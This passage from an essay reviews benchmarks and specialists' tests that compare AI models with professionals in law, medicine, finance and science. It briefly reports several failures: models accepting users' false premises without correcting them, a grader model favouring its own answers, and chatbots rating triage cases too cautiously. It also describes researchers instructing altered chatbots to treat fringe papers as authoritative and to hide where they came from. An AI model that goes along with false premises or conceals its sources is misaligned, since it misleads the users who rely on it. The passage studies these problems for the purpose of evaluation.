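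## Benchmarks that compare models with professionals

An advertiser who had to prove that a general-purpose model performs like an expert would probably start with a benchmark that compares the model with qualified people. Several such benchmarks exist, and models now beat the professionals on some of them. The benchmarks differ in who asked the questions, who judged the answers and what counted as success, and a score's relevance to a lay user's own question depends on these details.

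### The bar exam and GPQA

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, traced that percentile to figures from February sittings, which attract many people who failed the previous July and tend to score lower. He compared the same answers with a July sitting and estimated that GPT-4 ranked below the 69th percentile overall and near the 48th on the essays. Among candidates who passed, the people a client could hire, he estimated that it ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

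Later in 2023, Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in each question's field, who had doctorates or were studying for them, got 65% right. Skilled non-experts trained in other fields got 34% right. They had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

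Those non-experts were unusually able lay users. When a company tells users to check important information, most people will run a web search, and on these questions clever people scored not far above chance after half an hour of searching. The gap is partly by design, because the question writers were trying to produce questions that outsiders couldn't look up, and it doesn't show how many everyday questions are this hard to check. Checking an answer may also be easier than finding one, since the reply supplies terms to search for.

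Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 92% of these questions right, and a non-expert checks it by working out her own answer and accepting the model's only when the two agree. If her mistakes are independent of the model's and spread evenly across the three wrong options, she will accept 34% of the model's right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. About 5% of the answers she accepts will be wrong, compared with 8% of all the model's answers, but she will also reject about two thirds of the right ones.

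The 92% is realistic, since Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 in November 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Newer models have little room to improve on that score, and companies now put more weight on Humanity's Last Exam, a larger collection of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 scored below 40% on it without tools such as web search. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026, gives that model's score as 74.2% with tools.

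### GDPval: finished work, judged by people in the same job

Most professional work, unlike an exam, has no answer key. In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such work directly. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then picked the occupations in those sectors that have the highest total wages and are done mainly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers.

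The researchers then recruited people who had at least four years' experience in these jobs and 14 on average. Each professional turned a piece of real work into a task, consisting of a request, any files needed, and the professional's finished product. A task took an expert about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220.

Another professional from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products, one of them the human expert's. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The headline figure, "wins or ties", is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's product at least as good as the human's. The blinding was imperfect because graders may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally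 referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored about 39%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 a month earlier, it said the model matched or beat experts in about half the cases. That figure probably came from an early version of the same benchmark.

The scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reports GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, its announcement included no GDPval score, possibly because the test had little left to measure. Patwardhan and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models. That would keep the benchmark useful to developers, but it would no longer compare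 models with professionals.

Counting ties as successes raises the scores, and 50% is therefore not the mark of equality that it seems to be. If a share t of comparisons end in ties, a model exactly as good as the experts will win half of the rest, and its score will be

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2.

If 20% of comparisons were ties, a model equal to the experts would score 60%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, which would indicate equality only if about 70% of its comparisons were ties. That seems unlikely, so graders probably preferred its work to the experts' overall on these tasks.

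Graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and on plain text. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs initially contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to render its files as images and inspect them before submitting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, although the instructions taught it nothing about law or nursing. Chatbots usually answer typed questions in plain text, and even GPT-5, which did best on plain text, had a low win rate there.

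The tasks also give the model much more help than a lay user would. A professional has written the request, attached the right files and included all the context, so the model can answer without asking anything. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Even the shorter prompts came from somebody who knew the job. A professional would have mentioned the eye of the woman with jaw pain, but she would have left it out because she didn't know it mattered.

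A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Other experts re-examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's work and most often rated them acceptable but weaker. They judged about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, that is a little under 2% of everything it produced. An employer with a review process can probably tolerate that rate, but a person acting alone on the advice might not notice a catastrophic answer.

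The paper's estimate of time saved depends on that review. If M is the time the model takes, R the time an expert needs to review the result, H the time the expert would need to do the whole task, and w the model's win rate, then trying the model once and redoing the work when it falls short takes on average

M + R + (1 − w)H.

For these tasks, an expert working alone took 404 minutes (H) and reviewing the model's output took 109 minutes (R). GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person, but after review and repairs the expert finished only 1.12 times faster than by working alone. With GPT-5.5's win rate and the same review time, the expert would finish a little over twice as fast. Most of the expert's time would then go to checking, which would still require someone qualified.

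### HealthBench Professional: points for each case

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI published in April 2026 alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, grades answers against a list of specific things they should contain, rather than by overall preference. Its 525 cases, drawn from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, cover paperwork, medical research and consultations about patients. The Decoder reports that doctors were trying to find the model's weaknesses in about a third of the cases, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

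Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, listing what earns an answer points and what loses them. In an invented example, a rubric awards 8 points for stopping a dangerous drug, 5 for ordering a kidney test and 2 for arranging a follow-up, and deducts 6 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that stops the drug and orders the test but recommends an unsafe dose earns 7 of 15 points, or 47%. OpenAI averages these percentages over all the cases, with an adjustment for length.

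GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Without the clinical service, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians. These scores are not percentages of cases answered correctly. The physicians' score doesn't mean their answers were unsafe, since a doctor writing for another clinician may lose points for leaving out things the colleague already knows.

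GPT-5.4 itself marked the answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested how much such choices affect scores. They work for TietAI, which has its own medical system to promote, built on Google's models. One version of that system scored 61.7 when GPT-5.4 marked its answers and 67.7 when Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same answers. In 115 of the 525 cases the clinician asks a follow-up question, and showing the system the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised the score by 5 to 6 points.

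The length adjustment is also debatable. Answers lose nearly 5 points for every 1,600 characters beyond 2,000. Padding deserves a penalty, but the adjustment can also penalize useful content, such as a warning about a drug interaction. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco shortened their system's replies, GPT-5.4's marks went up by about 1 point and Gemini's went down by about 2.

ChatGPT for Clinicians led the physicians by 15.3 points, more than any of these effects. GPT-5.4 on its own led by only 4.4 points, which is less than some of them, so a different marker or set-up might have removed its lead. OpenAI published no confidence intervals or individual answers that would resolve this. There is little sign that GPT-5.4, as the marker, strongly favoured its own family. It gave the final version of TietAI's Gemini-based system 62.7, a higher score than ChatGPT for Clinicians received, though the difference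 is within the margin of error.

For lay users, a more important limit is that clinicians asked all the questions. A doctor who consults the model supplies the relevant findings and can usually recognise an odd recommendation. The InclusionMed Collaboration (*InclusionMed*, 2026) examined 388 medical benchmarks, selected four that were sound, usable and still hard enough to separate current models, and added its own private benchmark, which tests diagnosis. None of the five is mainly about helping patients and the public. The collaboration excluded the original HealthBench, which includes patients' conversations, because its scores didn't distinguish the models well enough, and three tests of medical knowledge because models already scored near the maximum. Trials with members of the public have found that medical benchmark scores poorly predict how those users fare.

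The collaboration also broke down newer models' results on HealthBench Professional by skill. Across ten leading models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. The rubrics differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but all ten models scored higher on communication than on decisions. This is unfortunate for lay readers, who can judge whether an explanation is clear and considerate but can't judge the clinical decision it is based on.

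### Remote Labor Index: projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, product design, data analysis and video animation. The agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps, received the same brief and files as the freelancers. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

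By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic. A statement made thirteen months earlier about what AI can't do would therefore have been badly misleading. Still, Fable 5.2 failed on more than half of the projects and GPT-6 Astra on about four fifths, even though several months before, an older OpenAI model had matched or beaten professionals in 85% of GDPval comparisons.

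The two results are compatible. Many of the freelance projects end in a building plan, an animation or another complicated file, which one serious defect can make unacceptable. GDPval's tasks are mostly shorter and more precisely specified, and a grader only has to prefer one product to another. The index is also a poor measure of how well a model gives advice, because an agent that can't animate a logo may still explain a lease well. But its results do refute the idea that a high score on one broad test of professional work carries over to professional work in general.

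### Humanity's First Exam: right once and right every time

A client expects an accountant who can do a tax return on Monday to be able to do a similar one on Tuesday. Most benchmarks don't measure this consistency in models. They report how often a single attempt succeeds, or whether any of several attempts does, which measures a model near its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model succeeds on every attempt at a task.

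A benchmark by researchers at Google has 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during testing. They grouped the questions in families of four, an original and three close variants. Four people tried each original with pen and paper, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them got it right. On the remaining originals, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute per question.

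The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try, better than the people did. The stricter test requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen times in a row. The same five models passed it for 86% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

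The researchers did not ask the human participants to answer sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. They also chose questions that models tend to get wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only families, the top nine models passed the stricter test between 83% and 97% of the time. A person typing a question about a pension should expect fewer errors of this kind than the overall figures suggest.

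The pattern of the failures is a bigger problem for lay users than their number. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. A user whose own question was the fourth could have tested the model on the other three and seen only correct answers. Goldman considers a track record on similar questions the best evidence for trusting an expert, but that record would not have helped her predict the failure.

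A user's sense of what is difficult can also mislead her about where a model will fail. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of question and found that the kinds hardest for people tended to be easiest for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models often failed at counting objects. A client who sees a human adviser handle the hard part of a problem well can reasonably trust the adviser with the simple part, but a user may still need to check the simple part of a model's answer.

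Asking the same question again would catch only some of these errors. If each attempt had carried an independent 2.2% chance of error, GPT-6.2 Astra would have answered correctly on all sixteen attempts only about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4% because its mistakes clustered on a few questions. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, so the user would have seen the same wrong answer each time.

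### AA-Omniscience: answering wrongly instead of abstaining

A reliable adviser also says when she can't answer a question. On most benchmarks a blank answer and a wrong one both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge in many fields by the company Artificial Analysis, deducts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

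In November 2025 the most accurate models were Grok 4 and GPT-5, which both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all the questions and declined to answer about 22%, while GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% and declined about 12%. A lay user would be better off with Grok 4 because it gave fewer wrong answers for her to catch. Only three models at the launch had more right answers than wrong ones.

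These scores are more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. The questions were also difficult, and a model that can search the web has access to more information than one relying on memory. But the scores contradict the PhD-level claims that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had made for the same two models a few months earlier, since an expert in any topic would at least know which questions she couldn't answer.

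### Mathematics and "any topic"

Models have proved major open results in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 proved a long-standing fact about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be to guarantee that some pattern appears, and that proof also passed a check in Lean. Hardly any professional mathematician has a comparable result, so "PhD-level" now understates what models can do in this field.

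This success in mathematics is some evidence of models' ability in other fields. Long proofs require careful reasoning that is also useful in tax and medicine, and new models tend to improve at many things at once. Since 2023, models have improved in other fields as well as in mathematics. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, every score in Anthropic's comparison table rose, including those for scientific research and freelance projects.

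Mathematics is unusual because a computer can easily check whether a proof is correct. A developer can have a model attempt a proof thousands of times, use a program to reject the failures, and train the model on the successes. Users can also rely on the check instead of trusting the model. No program can do the same for advice about whether to contest a will, because the facts are incomplete and the outcome may take years to appear, so the person asking has only the model's answer to rely on.

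The same models' scores on different tests show that their abilities are still uneven. The table combines results from Kelly and colleagues, *InclusionMed* and Anthropic. The health administration tasks include deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment in advance.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 96.8 | 91.2 | 85.7 |
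| Humanity's First Exam, all sixteen tries | 83.4 | 63.0 | 49.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | 67.7 | 65.6 |
| HealthBench Professional, patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| HealthBench Professional, clinical decisions | 63.6 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| Health administration tasks | 16.0 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8 | 21.3 | 17.9 |

The rows use different scoring rules, so scores cannot be compared across rows. The order of the models within a row is more informative, and it varies from row to row. GPT-6 Astra is the best of the three on easy questions and the worst on very hard ones. It is well ahead at talking to patients but last at paperwork. A user who chose it for its health scores and then asked it to deal with her insurer would be using the weakest of the three for that task.

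The tests also cover too little to support a claim about every subject. GDPval, the broadest of them, covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which its researchers had wage figures. It leaves out work that depends on talking to people or on confidential records, and a family lawyer spends much of the day on both.

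## Specialists' tests of chatbot answers in medicine, law, finance and science

Most benchmarks that compare models with professionals come from companies that build models. Specialists outside those companies have also tested chatbots, usually by asking them questions from their own field and judging the answers themselves. No lay users take part, so these tests measure the model alone. But many cover advice that a lay user might act on, and several count the most serious errors.

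### ChatGPT Health and four emergency cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage (its judgment of how urgently someone needs care). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and examination findings. They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

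ChatGPT Health, running the model GPT-5-mini, had to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the correct answers beforehand. In half the cases, which the researchers called edge cases, either of two neighbouring letters counted as correct.

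In the other half, ChatGPT Health chose the right letter 66% of the time. It did best on cases that could wait for weeks (93%) and much worse at the extremes. It sent people to a doctor in 65% of responses to cases they could have managed at home, and it rated the urgency too low in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the 52% figure that made the study well known.

Those 64 responses come from four cases covering two diagnoses, as Ramaswamy and colleagues show in their supplement. One is an asthma attack that has lasted 12 hours even though the patient has used an inhaler four times. The other is early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health often named the warning signs and then reassured the patient, for example because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

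After a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six diagnoses, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%, though this figure too depends on which diagnoses the researchers chose. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies but doesn't mention how few there were.

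Dismissive comments from a relative apparently made the system's advice less stable in borderline cases, but the figures hardly show that they led it to recommend waiting. In these cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone had played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when nobody had commented on them. Only 21 of the 40 shifts across both groups were towards less urgent care. In clear cases, the comments had no significant effect.

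The researchers also tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health is meant to show a crisis-line message when the risk is high, and it did so in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient, who had named a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also contained laboratory values and vital signs. A lay user would be unlikely to guess that adding test results might remove the warning.

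### What the forced answer changed

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse Today. The study's prompt required the system to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much of the error rate came from such instructions.

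In their first experiment, the researchers wrote their own scenarios, including an asthma attack. GPT-5.2 told the asthma patient to go to the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with the letter of an option, and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the attempts with letters and all 25 in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the answer format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

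In a second experiment, which complicated this result, they gave the 60 original cases to six models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and separately varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

| Message | Answer | Accepted answers, all 60 cases | Emergency responses rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
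| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free text produced the worst results, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves triage. The scoring partly explains the results. Asked about possible ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also among the models tested, then had to assign this advice a letter, and they often chose C. A clinician who audited a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

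The 52% depends on four cases, the answer format and a clinical standard that at least one doctor disputes, so it is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to it and tested other models. Those models also did badly in every format on the version with only the asthma patient's symptoms, so having to answer with a letter can't fully explain the errors. If the guidelines behind the original answer are right, telling that patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours is a dangerous mistake.

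Conditional advice also leaves part of the triage to the patient. A doctor can reasonably say "go in if your ketones are high" to someone who owns a meter and knows what ketones are, but someone who doesn't may remember only that she should be seen today. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment would let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

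A model can rate a case as a possible emergency and still advise waiting, because its advice also depends on how much risk it treats as justifying a trip to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested the two steps separately. They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do.

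Let p be that probability, and suppose that missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Staying at home then has an expected cost of pr, and going has an expected cost of 1 − p. The patient should go when pr is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + r).

If both errors are equally bad, she should go when the probability of an emergency is above 50%. The threshold falls to about 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad as the other error, and to about 9% if it is ten times as bad.

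On the Mount Sinai cases, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. By July 2026, Yamin and colleagues had tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. GPT-5-mini ranked the cases well by urgency. When the researchers told it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than a needless trip, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from the system's threshold for calling a case an emergency. However, the tests used the same four emergency cases, and the researchers couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health's exact set-up.

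The right threshold for sending someone to hospital also depends on the person. Someone who lives alone two hours from a hospital may want a different threshold from someone who lives next door to one. A lay user normally sees only the recommendation, so she can't tell whether "see your doctor this week" means that an emergency is very unlikely or that the model's threshold is high.

Other recent tests have found mostly false alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases in March 2026. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots rated the urgency too low, always by one level. In 97% of all 786 errors, they rated the case as too urgent. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, they chose the right level only about 20% of the time. Their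 stated confidence did not help identify errors, since it was high in 96% of the responses, including all 23 missed emergencies.

Some of these errors reflect disagreement about the right answer. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the same cases, pairs of clinicians chose the same level only 63% of the time. GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages from patients or relatives. These messages were typically more than 500 words long and were meant to contain every relevant fact, but a distressed person is unlikely to write anything so complete.

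In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 models, ten times each, on 45 descriptions that people had posted in an online community when deciding whether to seek care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, released in 2024, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested in January 2026, made 217 errors in 450 attempts, all but one of them too cautious.

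Thirty of the 45 people needed a doctor but not an emergency department. A program that gave everyone that advice would have been right 67% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2. But it would have missed both emergencies, which GPT-5.2 always caught, so accuracy alone is a poor way to compare them. The result still means that someone with a minor complaint learns little when a chatbot tells her to see a doctor, since it would probably have said so anyway.

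### Diagnosis in primary care

A written case gives the model all the facts, but a doctor usually has to ask for them. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) came closer to a consultation in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, using 150 invented cases in Polish with another language model playing the patient. The patient began with a sentence or two about the complaint and gave the rest only when asked. In such a test, a model would probably get no information about the eyes of the woman with jaw pain unless it asked.

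Eight Polish physicians, five specialists and three residents, listed the right diagnosis first in 57.0% of cases. Four general-purpose models tested in August 2026 did better: Kimi K3 reached 78.7%, Claude Opus 5 74.0%, GPT-5.6 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7%. Reviewers rated 26% of the physicians' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5% of Claude Opus 5's and 21% of Gemini's. A correct diagnosis was only weakly related to a good treatment plan, so confirming the diagnosis later gives a patient little evidence about the treatment.

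Six of the nine authors have ties to Doctorina, a medical AI product that came first in the study with 82.0%. They therefore had a reason to want the physicians to do badly, but no obvious reason to flatter the general models, which compete with their product. The set-up was also hard on the physicians. Each worked through 30 consultations in a session of about six hours, by text alone and without reference works. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from a person or a machine, and different reviewers marked the general models more than two months later. The models' lead over these eight physicians is probably too large to be due entirely to the marking, but it may not hold for doctors in their own practices.

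### General models and specialised clinical tools

Doctors increasingly use AI tools built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references. The first draft of *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two clinical tools on 1,000 benchmark questions, and the general models did better.

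The peer reviewers objected that half the test was circular, because OpenAI had built one of the two benchmarks, an OpenAI model marked the answers, and another OpenAI model came first. The general models might also have seen the questions in training, and no physician had judged the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by collecting 100 questions that clinicians at a New York hospital system had asked a GPT model during routine work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing their source. The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, and the two clinical tools averaged 3.17 and 3.24. All twelve physicians ranked the general models higher. One reviewer still wanted the authors to account for changes in model versions between drafts and to sort the errors into types.

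A larger study later reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, with ties in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

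Each side won on questions from its own users, which may explain part of the conflict. OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, and about half of the graders had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among graders without accounts, and smaller still on questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, but didn't disappear. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, and graders tended to judge longer answers more accurate. The two studies don't settle whether a specialised tool gives doctors better answers, and neither tested questions from patients.

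Feng and colleagues also had the models grade the same pairs. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers and tended to rank the four systems in the opposite order to the physicians. This is a reason for caution about HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4 graded answers that included its own.

A preference for one answer doesn't show that the other was unsafe. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation of safety, in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. If a lay user recognised a fifth of the unsafe answers, an optimistic guess for subtle errors, she would still accept about 4 to 10 unsafe answers per 100 questions.

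### Law and personal finance

The result for lawyers is comparable to that for physicians. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published a test of legal research with about 200 questions on American law. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%. Three specialised legal tools were about as accurate as ChatGPT but scored higher for the quality of their sources, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%.

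Weak sourcing is a serious fault in legal research, because a lawyer has to be able to cite authority for a statement, and courts have caught lawyers filing citations that a chatbot invented. A lay user is in a worse position, because she may not know that a genuine case comes from the wrong state or has since been overruled. The test also used questions already framed in legal terms, whereas someone in a dispute with her landlord first has to work out which facts matter and which law applies.

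The British consumer group Which? used questions closer to what its readers might ask. In late 2025 it put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts graded the answers. The scores covered clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they aren't error rates. Perplexity did best with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%.

One question was how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. An ISA is a British savings account with tax-free returns, and the allowance was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. Google's Gemini advised withholding money from a builder after a job went wrong. Which? warned that this could put the customer in breach of contract.

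The ISA error is particularly hard for a lay user to catch because she made it herself. A financial adviser would have corrected her figure for the allowance before discussing investments. If a chatbot's answer uses the wrong figure, its advice about shares and cash may still be sensible, and nothing in it would prompt her to check the allowance.

These tools are about a year old, and newer models have done much better on finished professional work such as GDPval's tasks. But professionals wrote those tasks, so the improvement doesn't show how often a newer model would correct a client's mistaken premise.

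### Physics questions and fringe papers

Models can accept false premises in science too. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues asked a group of unnamed chatbots to write up an invented discovery. They told the chatbots that LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves, had observed a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the chatbots pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none mentioned that the waves from such a heavy black hole would have too low a frequency for LIGO to detect.

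Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational wave physicists for 45 years, wrote the prompt. He concedes that writing it took considerable expertise and that it lies outside mainstream discussion. An ordinary person is unlikely to ask for such a paper, but a journalist could well ask a chatbot to explain a claim that turns out to be impossible.

The results were much better on straightforward questions. In November 2025, two physicists marked GPT-5.1's answers to 11 questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. The marks ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10 and averaged nearly 8. Experts can disagree about such answers. When asked whether a deeper law explains the constant, GPT-5.1 replied that no law had yet done so but that one probably would. One physicist gave this answer 10 and the other 6.

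Collins and colleagues then built two altered versions of ChatGPT. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts many papers outside mainstream science. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. This required no retraining. Selecting the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and writing the instructions took a few more. The altered versions scored between 0 and 2. Their answers included claims that the fine-structure constant follows from the golden ratio or from the best way to pack spheres.

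The low marks therefore don't measure how often ordinary ChatGPT is wrong about physics. They do show that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, since the same underlying model wrote both sets of answers in confident, detailed prose. The authors who weren't physicists could not tell the good answers from the bad ones without help, and an ordinary reader who didn't know about the experiment would probably do no better. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that anyone would currently come across such a version by accident, but a user who did would get no warning from its style.

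The table lists the main tests by how they were run and how closely their questions resemble those a lay user would ask. The closest use ordinary wording but leave out the follow-up questions and the decision the user makes afterwards.

| Field | Model and test date | Who graded | Result | Closeness to a lay question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini), January 2026 | Answers set by three physicians | 33 of 64 emergency responses too low, in four cases; 0 of 128 in textbook emergencies | Partial: full facts, forced letter |
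| Emergency triage, same cases | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Fable 5, by July 2026 | Same answers | 94–100% of emergencies caught; 12–28% false alarms | Partial: full facts |
| Psychiatric triage | 15 chatbots, March 2026 | Preset levels, checked by a psychiatrist | 5.5% of emergency responses too low | Partial: long, complete messages |
| Whether to seek care | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, January 2026 | Answers set by two physicians | 52% right; nearly all errors too cautious | Close: real descriptions, forced choice |
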